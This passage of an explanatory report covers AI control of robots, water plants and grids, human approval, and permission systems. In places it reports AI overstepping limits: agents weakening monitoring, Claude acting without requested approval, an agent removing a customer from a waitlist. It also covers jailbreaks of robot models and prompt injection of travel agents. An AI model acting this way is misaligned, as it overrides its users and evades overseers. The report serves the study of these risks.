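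Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training had markedly improved the model and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A few weeks is short for an industrial project, but the robot was still doing one prepared task in a known place. This fits Zhu and Cai's judgement that robots have shown they can work within set bounds, but not that they can be left alone in open surroundings.

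### A simulated humanoid with ten jobs

General-purpose language models can also control a humanoid without a robotics company preparing them for each job. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could save only notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

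OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 41.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving a package | Every model succeeded every time |
| Play a melody, add on an abacus, fit a part onto a cart | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Put a dish in the dishwasher | All models together managed 5 in 90 attempts |
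| Put laundry in the washing machine | No model got a single item in |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes were unevenly spread. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks, including walking, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. It did best where objects are rigid and the goal is exact. Clothes are harder to handle because they fold and slip as the hand closes, and loading a dish is harder because it has to fit between the prongs of a rack.

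These figures are weak evidence of safety around people. Mistakes in simulation do no damage, and the scores measure only whether the robot finished the task, even if it would have hit someone along the way. But the models had only five practice attempts per task, far fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations that motion models typically need. If they can learn from so few attempts on real robots, owners could give the robots new jobs without hiring a specialist.

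### A robot dog, with and without Claude

Anthropic's Project Fetch, published in November 2025, tested whether Claude could help people who weren't robotics experts program a robot. Eight Anthropic employees formed two teams of four and tried to get a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself.

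The experiment had only eight participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It still shows that a model can affect machines it never controls directly, by writing code that a person runs. The Claude team nearly caused a collision when it told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

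By July 2026 Berman and colleagues, also working with Anthropic, had language models steer the same kind of robot themselves. The models sent commands such as "forward" or "turn" to a ready-made walking program. Some could find a table marked with a blue X about 25 feet away, but none could complete a loop of the office corridors. They missed turns, or turned too far and went back the way they came.

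Two of the mistakes could have caused damage. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead of the robot but wrongly judged that it was out of the way. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table it was looking for and sent the robot charging at the glass. People stopped the robot both times.

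### Limits that do not depend on the model

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that protection is imperfect. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test consists of hundreds of harmful robot instructions disguised as ordinary ones. Its planning model from July resisted 82% of them, and its newer general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5%, according to 凤凰网. At that rate, about one disguised instruction in 200 still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying. Physical limits on a robot apply no matter why it receives a dangerous command.

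| Limit | Can a software command change it? |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop wired to the motors' power | No |
| Stop command sent through the robot's main software | Yes, since faulty or altered software may ignore it |
| Fence with a switch on the gate | No, if the switch is wired to a separate safety circuit |
| Speed and force limits in the robot's ordinary program | Yes |
| Speed and force limits in a separate safety controller | Only with access to that controller's settings |
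| The motors' maximum strength and the arm's reach | No |
| Battery life | Only by using less power or going to recharge |
| Wear and broken parts | No, though gentler movement slows wear |
| Remote human operator | Yes, the company can pass control between the person and the model |

On most industrial robots, the red emergency-stop button opens a circuit that cuts power to the motors, and a person has to reset the button by hand before the robot can restart. No output from an AI model can override this. But someone has to be near enough to press the button in time. Cutting power also makes a humanoid fall over, such as the Unitree G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms. The safest stop for a robot that balances may be to crouch before losing power, which requires its software to keep working for another second or two.

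Factories have traditionally used fences to keep people away from strong robots, and opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot. A fence can't protect people from a humanoid meant to work beside them or in a home, so limits on its speed and force become more important. A 20-kilogram arm moving at a quarter of a metre a second, a common limit when someone is programming a robot at close range, has about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy. At two metres a second it has 40 joules, 64 times as much.

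How reliable a speed limit is therefore depends on where the engineer sets it. If the limit is a number in a program the model can edit, the model can raise it by mistake or because someone tricked it. A separate safety controller can measure the arm's speed and cut the power if the arm moves too fast, whatever the model commands. But an agent with the controller's password could change the limit there too. A weak motor is a firmer limit, because no command can make it push harder than its design allows.

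Batteries limit how long a mobile robot can act. The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge. Software can send a robot to its charger, and a few humanoids can swap their own batteries, but both depend on people to install the equipment and supply the power. Joints, cables and fingers also wear out and need replacing. A planning model could order the parts, but in nearly all cases a technician still has to fit them.

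Some home robots depend on remote workers too. The company 1X, which began taking orders for its Neo humanoid in October 2025, lets owners book an employee who wears a virtual-reality headset and guides the robot through chores it hasn't learned. The owner has to approve the session. A video of such a robot folding shirts may therefore show the operator's skill rather than the model's. These sessions also produce training data, so operators should have less to do as the model learns. The company could then use a software update to let the model do those chores itself.

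## Do AI systems run power grids, water plants and factories?

AI systems at some water plants and in parts of a few factories already set valves, pumps and chemical doses without human approval. Grid operators mostly use AI for forecasts, maintenance planning and paperwork. In all these industries, older software with fixed rules still handles most automatic control, and AI systems usually work through that software rather than replacing it.

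### From the valve to the office

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and sorts equipment by how close it is to the physical process. In a water plant, a sensor measures the level in a tank (Level 0), and a local controller opens the inlet valve when the level falls (Level 1). Operators in the control room watch the tank on a screen and can change the controller's target (Level 2). Site-wide systems store past readings and plan maintenance (Level 3), and office computers handle bills, orders and email (Levels 4 and 5).

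The guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 gives examples of AI at each level:

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | None acting here, but the devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Control room | Models that look for early signs of a fault and alert operators |
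| 3 | Site-wide systems | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office networks | Language models and agents that help with business processes or analyse plant data |

Nearly all of the systems in these examples only read data or give advice, except the small models at Level 1, which take part in control. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some plants already depart from this pattern. For instance, the language model that adjusts setpoints on an air-handling plant does a job that belongs at about Level 2.

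### The system that shuts equipment down

Plants that handle dangerous pressures or chemicals usually have a second set of controls, called a safety instrumented system. If the pressure in a tank rises too far, this system closes the feed valve or cuts power to the heater, whatever the main controls are commanding. According to *Safety systems*, a set of lecture notes, the main controls run continuously and change often, while the safety system acts only when needed and engineers rarely modify it.

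The safety system needs its own sensors, logic and valves. *Engineering 101*, from the engineering consultancy E2G, describes this independence as a requirement of both the international standard IEC 61511 and American workplace safety rules. If the safety system shared a pressure sensor with the main controls and that sensor stuck at a normal reading, the main controls would keep heating the tank and the safety system would never react.

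Some safeguards work without a computer. Kenexis' *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018) lists pressure relief alongside alarms, emergency isolation valves and fire detection. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and no software command can hold it shut.

Engineers estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the failure rates of the layers. Suppose the main controls let the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then burst about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year). An AI system that pushed the pressure into the danger zone once a month would raise the risk to about once in 83 years (12 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.012 a year), even with the safety system unchanged. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so the true risk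 would be higher if they shared a sensor.

### What AI adds to old automation

A conventional controller uses a formula tuned by an engineer to correct any departure from its target. This works well for keeping a tank at a fixed level, but less well when the right target depends on many changing conditions, so people have often chosen the target themselves.

One example is the dosing of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how operators at K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, used to test the water in a laboratory, compare the result with reference tables and adjust the dose by hand. When the water changed suddenly, this took more than half an hour. K-water's AI instead sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, including muddy water and water with too much algae, and predicts the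 right dose from live readings.

The AI in this case is a set of statistical models trained on one to three years of records. They can respond faster than a laboratory test, but they may do badly in conditions missing from those records. For example, a once-in-twenty-years flood has about a 14% chance of occurring in any three-year period (1 − 0.95³).

How much control such a system has depends on what happens to its output. A model that forecasts demand or detects a worn bearing from its vibration only needs to read data and raise an alert. An advisory system recommends a setting, which an operator then enters or ignores. Other systems send settings directly to a controller. K-water uses all three types. According to its *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the maintenance and video systems raise alerts, the energy system suggests operating plans, and the treatment system operates equipment.

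The most valuable AI system is not necessarily the one with the most authority. K-water reports that its AI saves about $6.8 million a year. Fault detection accounts for $3.15 million of that by making inspections cheaper, and direct control accounts for $1.94 million by lowering chemical and disinfection costs.

### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google introduced an AI system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres, and operators decided which ones to apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the recommendations but found that applying them took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar energy savings without the manual work, and by 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly.

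Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action it had low confidence in and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. It then sent the best action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against separate limits. Operators could switch from AI mode to conventional rules at any time, and the system switched automatically if the AI broke a safety limit.

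Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. At launch, each unit of cooling still took 12% less energy than it had historically, and nine months later it took about 30% less.

Google later extended AI cooling to its data centres worldwide, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026), which credits it with a 40% cut in cooling energy. That figure comes from the advisory stage, so it is not evidence that direct control saves more energy than advice. The clearer benefit of direct control was that operators no longer had to carry out each change. Gao went on to co-found Phaidra, which sells similar control systems to other industrial sites.

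Cooling was a fairly low-risk place to start, because temperatures in a large building change slowly and, if the AI had failed, most of the immediate damage would have been to Google's own equipment. By contrast, mistakes at a water plant can make the public ill.

### Water, gas and electricity

By October 2025 K-water had introduced its AI at 43 treatment plants. The system has authority to adjust inlet valves, mixer speeds, and doses of coagulant, chlorine and ozone on its own, as often as every one to five minutes. It can run the treatment at all 43 plants, but Shin doesn't say what share of the time it does.

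Korean cities are following. Daejeon planned to fully operate AI-based coagulant dosing at one plant from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. In April 2026, Busan launched a project that includes autonomous operation of a whole plant, according to Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026).

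K-water is also adding generative AI, which includes language models, to its autonomous system, according to MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026). The new model will add little to AI's control of the plant if it only explains readings to operators, but if it can change a dose, K-water will be using generative AI much closer to the physical process than in CISA's examples.

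AI runs the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Acid gases typically include hydrogen sulphide, which can kill people at low concentrations. The supplier, Yokogawa, calls the software "AI agents". It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, and is not a language model.

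Yokogawa first trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, then gave them control in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the unit now uses 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power. The agents act on their own, but the companies were still evaluating them when they announced the results in October 2025.

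PJM, which coordinates the grid for more than 65 million people in the eastern United States, gives AI much less authority. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". PJM uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect new power plants. The tool checks, for example, whether applicants have shown that they control the site, and it flags possible deficiencies for staff. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that Texas's grid operator is working with MIT on machine learning for similar planning.

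| Where | What the AI does | Grade of authority |
|---|---|---|
| K-water, 43 plants | Sets valves and chemical doses | Acts alone |
| K-water's maintenance system | Warns of faults and suggests causes | Advises |
| Fadhili gas plant | Controls the removal of acid gases | Acts alone, under evaluation in late 2025 |
| PJM | Reviews applications to connect power plants | Reads and advises |

Grid operators already use automation. Protective relays disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second, and other software adjusts power stations every few seconds to match demand. These systems follow rules that engineers can inspect. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who believes that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. A utility that has to explain a blackout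 to its regulator has good reason to avoid such a system.

Physical differences between the systems may matter too. A water plant can store treated water for hours, which gives staff time to find a mistake. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and a failure in one place can spread to others.

### What governments advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles for owners of critical infrastructure:

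1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its output and keep their manual skills.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job. Owners should also protect plant data and ask vendors for the ability to switch AI features off.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and with tests on separate equipment before the AI touches a live plant.
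4. Embed oversight and failsafes, so that people can intervene and the plant can run without the AI.

CISA warns against using language models for safety decisions because of concerns about their reliability. The models can fabricate information, and they may produce different outputs from the same input because their developers usually build in some randomness. It is also hard to find out why a model recommended something, which makes its mistakes harder to diagnose.

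For AI that only makes recommendations, CISA suggests using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For AI that controls equipment, it suggests requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a different reading. This works only if the operator can judge the situation in time. Owners should also decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Google's cooling system already had such a fallback in 2018.

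The guidance imposes no requirements. Existing safety rules still apply, but the plant's owner usually decides how much authority to give the AI. By comparison, Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah before its AI could renew prescriptions, and Waymo needed a permit from California.

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from five of the same countries published further advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It deals mainly with language-model agents on ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the earlier guidance for operational technology. Under its main rule, which is stricter than anything in that guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. An owner who followed this rule would not let a language-model agent set chlorine doses.

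It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts, and it might not classify this as a risky action that needs approval. It recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges, making them stop and ask when a situation is uncertain, and preferring actions that people can reverse. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that completed its user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

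The separation between IT and operational technology is weaker in practice than in the two documents. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* argues that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their control systems, but that an agent on an engineer's laptop has whatever access the engineer has. If the engineer has logged in to a control-room screen, the agent may be able to use it too.

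### A dangerous dose of chlorine

The following example uses invented but realistic numbers. A water plant normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Impurities use up 1.5 of this, and the remaining 0.5 keeps the water safe on its way to customers. One day the AI misinterprets a reading and requests 20 milligrams per litre.

| Layer | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Limits in the AI's own software | The software rejects any dose above 4 |
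| Local controller | It has a separate limit of 4 and refuses the command |
| Dosing pump | At full speed it can add only 6 |
| Control-room alarm | It sounds when the chlorine left in the water passes 2, and an operator can switch to manual |
| Independent safety system | It uses its own sensor and stops the pump when the chlorine left in the water reaches 4 |
| Storage tank | It holds several hours of water, which staff can keep back |

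The first layer should be enough. If both software limits failed, the pump would run at full speed and leave about 4.5 milligrams per litre in the water (6 − 1.5). The alarm would sound, and if nobody responded, the safety system would stop the pump. The later layers don't depend on why the AI made the mistake.

A less extreme setting can be more dangerous. Suppose a faulty main chlorine sensor reads 1.0 when the true value is 0.5. The AI lowers the dose from 2 to 1.5 to bring the reading back to 0.5. The screen now looks normal, but impurities use up all the chlorine and the water leaves the plant with no protection against germs. No layer blocks the dose of 1.5, because it is within the permitted range and the safety system guards only against too much chlorine.

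An old-fashioned controller using the same sensor would make the same mistake. An AI system with more data might detect that the dose no longer fits the condition of the water, or it might have learned to rely on the faulty sensor. A laboratory test or a second sensor with a lower limit would catch the error. But the plant would then have to stop supplying water, which also harms people, so engineers may be reluctant to automate that shutdown.

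Staff can also disable a layer of protection. One worker might raise the software limits to disinfect a new pipe and forget to lower them, and a colleague might then bypass the safety system for an afternoon to recalibrate its sensor. If the AI requested 20 milligrams during that time, the size of the pump would be the only automatic limit left. Intruders can disable a safety system too, and the malware TRITON targeted one.

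A safety system also protects only its own site. If K-water sent all 43 plants an updated model that slightly underestimated how much chlorine they needed, each plant's dose would look normal. Updating one plant first and waiting for laboratory results would limit the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar phased approach for agents.

Many small devices on a power grid can together have the effect of one large one. *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (World Economic Forum, 2026) argues that AI is turning buildings and batteries into autonomous energy managers. If one company's AI scheduled 400,000 home batteries and switched them all from supplying 5 kilowatts to drawing 5, the grid would suddenly be 4 gigawatts short (400,000 × 10 kilowatts). Engineers plan mainland Europe's grid to withstand a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. Each battery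 would be within its own limits, and the grid operator would not have given the AI any authority. If reserves could not make up the difference, automatic relays would cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

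## How well does human approval limit an AI system?

In Utah, doctors approve an AI system's first prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, and Robinhood's customers can approve their agents' trades one by one. People can also set limits on a system in advance, watch it and interrupt when something goes wrong, or check its work afterwards, and each arrangement prevents different mistakes.

### Before, during or after the act

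Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. An accountant could control the payments in four ways:

| Form of control | In the example | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | The accountant confirms every payment | A mistake that is visible in the request | A mistake that the request doesn't show |
| Standing permission within limits | The agent may pay known suppliers up to $2,000 each | Any payment outside the limits | A wrong payment inside the limits |
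| Supervision with power to interrupt | The accountant watches the payments go out and can stop them | The rest of a run that has started to go wrong | Payments that leave before the accountant reacts |
| Review afterwards | The accountant checks the books each month | The same mistake next month | The original mistake, unless the bank can recover the money |

Organisations can combine these forms or switch between them, as Utah does when a pilot programme moves from advance approval to later review. The company might give the agent standing permission for small payments to known suppliers and require approval for everything else. The accountant would then get fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

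An approval covers only what the person can see. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step. An accountant might approve "pay this month's invoices" without learning that one supplier's bank account number has changed. And if an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person is merely being notified and has no control over the action.

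One person can also review only so many requests carefully. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of "span of control" from management studies, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. They argue that organisations need to know how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and that the number will be lower for critical tasks. If five agents each request approval every two minutes, a supervisor who does nothing else has an average of 24 seconds for each request.

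### Written instructions and software rules

A company that wants its agent to spend no more than $500 can put that limit in the agent's written instructions or on its payment card. The model has to interpret a written instruction, and it might treat the $500 as a limit on each purchase instead of a total, or decide that an urgent request justifies an exception. The card issuer's software only compares the amount with the limit, so it declines a $600 payment whatever the model outputs.

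Misinterpretation can affect safety controls too: OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring.

A third option is to have another AI model check each action, as Claude Code now does by default. The checking model can assess things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether deleting a folder fits what the user asked for. But it can make mistakes, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead the checker.

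*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for their own agents. Twelve enforce the permissions without relying on an AI model's judgement, either with fixed code or by asking the user. Michael and Roesner also looked for rules precise enough for a computer to check, and for designs that demand little work from the user. No system had all three qualities, although Michael and Roesner think one could. No one had proved that the enforcement code in any of the 21 systems was correct, and a bug in that code could let a forbidden action through.

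Michael and Roesner then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude app, users can mark an action as "needs approval", but Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. For example, it created an email draft, and technical data in the browser showed that the app had marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose "needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked.

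ChatGPT was stricter in its ordinary chat mode, where it asked before every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, it operates a browser on a remote computer, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser. ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking, although it needed permission to do so in chat mode.

### Turning "handle my travel" into limits

Zhu and Cai use the instruction "handle my travel" to show that a request may reveal little about what an agent is allowed to do. This one doesn't specify how much the agent can spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it can buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. A human assistant would know some of this and ask about the rest. Ordinary software can enforce these limits only once someone has stated them as amounts, names and dates.

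Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose defining authority by its effects rather than by a list of tools. Permission to use email, for example, leaves open who may receive what. In their design, an effect is an action on a particular thing, together with its recipients and any amount, such as sending a passport number to the airline or spending $400. Before the agent starts, the traveller grants a set of effects, C, for this one task. Each tool comes with a signed description of everything that a given call could do. If c is a call and κ(c) is the set of its possible effects, the software allows the call only if

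κ(c) ⊆ C.

In words, everything the call could do must be among the effects that the traveller granted. If a tool has no description, the software refuses the call. For a trip in March, the limits might be:

| What "handle my travel" leaves open | Limit that software can enforce | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | At most $1,200 for the whole trip | Refuses a booking that would take the total above $1,200 |
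| Route and dates | One of two named airports, leaving on 10 or 11 March | Refuses any other flight |
| Refunds | Refundable bookings only, unless the traveller approves | Holds a non-refundable booking until the traveller answers |
| Identity documents | The passport number may go only to the airline | Blocks any message that would send it elsewhere |
| Duration | The permission ends after 48 hours | Refuses later bookings |

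The spending limit has to cover everything that acts for the traveller. Suppose one agent books the flight and another the hotel, each for $700. If they check the budget at the same moment, both will find $1,200 available, and together they will spend $1,400. Wei and Xiong's design prevents this by reserving the money before each purchase. The first reservation leaves $500, so the second booking fails. Each purchase also has its own identification number, so an agent that loses its connection and tries again doesn't buy the same ticket twice.

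A spending limit on each task can still allow a large total. Ten trips at $1,200 each would cost $12,000, so the traveller also needs an overall limit, perhaps a monthly one. Wei and Xiong recommend fresh human approval for irreversible effects, in which they include payments, disclosures of information and physical movements. If the traveller later withdraws permission, the software can stop making new bookings, but it can't remove a passport number from a hotel's records.

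Wei and Xiong have specified this system but haven't measured how well it works in use. It depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. If a booking site passes passport numbers to another company and its description omits this, the software will allow the call. Every service also has to apply the checks, and many lack much simpler protection. In a 2026 study cited by Wei and Xiong, about 41% of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents didn't require callers to prove who they were. Limits on the traveller's own agent wouldn't stop a stranger from using such a server directly.

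An agent could stay within every limit in the table and still make a poor choice, such as a flight that leaves at 5 a.m. and has a nine-hour layover.

### When a stranger's text directs the agent

To book a trip, an agent has to process text from airlines, hotels and review sites, and any of it could contain a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction to the agent. These instructions can work because a language model receives the traveller's request and a hotel's web page as the same kind of input and can't reliably tell commands from information. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent can already use the traveller's payment card and email account. Security researchers call a program that is tricked into misusing its access for someone else a "confused deputy".

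Limiting the effects an agent can have helps because the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attempt to trick it. Wei and Xiong prove that outside text can influence which permitted effects an agent brings about but can't add new ones. The proof assumes that the tools' descriptions are accurate and that software checks every tool call. For example, if an agent is permitted to send a passport number only to an airline, text on a hotel's web page can't make it send the number to anyone else.

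The page could still influence the agent's choices within the limits. If the traveller has allowed any hotel under $200 a night, misleading text might steer the agent to a bad one. Allowing only three named hotels would reduce the risk, but the traveller would have to choose them first.

Approving each act protects the traveller less well in this situation, because a misdirected request can look normal. Many hotels ask for identification, so a request to send a copy of a passport may not seem odd. To judge it, the traveller would need to know who would receive the copy and that a web page had prompted the request. Wei and Xiong recommend that approval prompts state the consequence and offer a less intrusive alternative, such as showing the passport at the desk.

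### Do people catch the errors?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice on invented patients without harming anyone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

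Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points (14 × 6 ÷ 3).

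About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss may have been larger among those who did. Half the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, which is probably far more than a doctor would see at work. Frequent errors might make people more suspicious, so rare ones might be easier to miss. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

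Experience partly protects people from accepting an AI system's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

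Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output didn't significantly reduce that loss.

How well people catch an AI system's mistakes varies with the people and the task. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them on average. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. Distrust can also do harm, because people may overturn correct decisions. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a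 person to double-check it significantly lowered performance.

Better design can improve human checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a newer trial with 72 physicians with AI training and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, plus a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, their checking relied partly on other models, and a green light on a mistake that all three models shared might make doctors less careful.

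Human approval may also be a stronger check when people form their own judgement before seeing the AI's proposal. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found in a randomised experiment that trainee teachers were harder to mislead if they committed to a judgement first. A control room could ask an operator for a chlorine dose before displaying the AI's proposal, but the operator would then have to do the work that the AI was supposed to save.

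All these studies concern advice on difficult judgements, which is somewhat different from approving an agent's commands. There is little direct evidence on approval, and it is no more reassuring. In Anthropic's own experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Human approval is best treated as a filter that lets some errors through. If a reviewer catches 70% of dangerous requests and an agent makes ten in a year, three will go ahead on average. Even with a good reviewer, it is worth setting a firm limit on what those three can do.

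### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, monitor them and notice anomalies. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop it safely.

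Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Human oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A European water plant could probably let AI adjust chlorine doses every few minutes if trained staff could monitor the doses, override them and switch the AI off.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

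Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts the duty mainly on the company that supplies the system and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A hospital that gives a doctor two minutes per case can produce over-reliance even if the supplier's warning is clear. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since an authority would have to establish what an overseer was aware of. The trial in Pakistan supports their doubts about awareness as a remedy, because those physicians had been taught to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it was wrong.

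The Act is much stricter about identifying people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border control. If each person misses a false match 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if both see the same persuasive score from the AI, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the combined rate will be closer to 20%.

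The main commitment between the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons is a political statement, not a treaty. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't provide for inspections or define human control.

It also covers only the decision itself. AI could analyse the radar data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a human formally made the decision. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. The wider promise matters because a leader with a few minutes to decide would have little chance to check an AI's assessment.

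### Does a human check make a bad system look safe?

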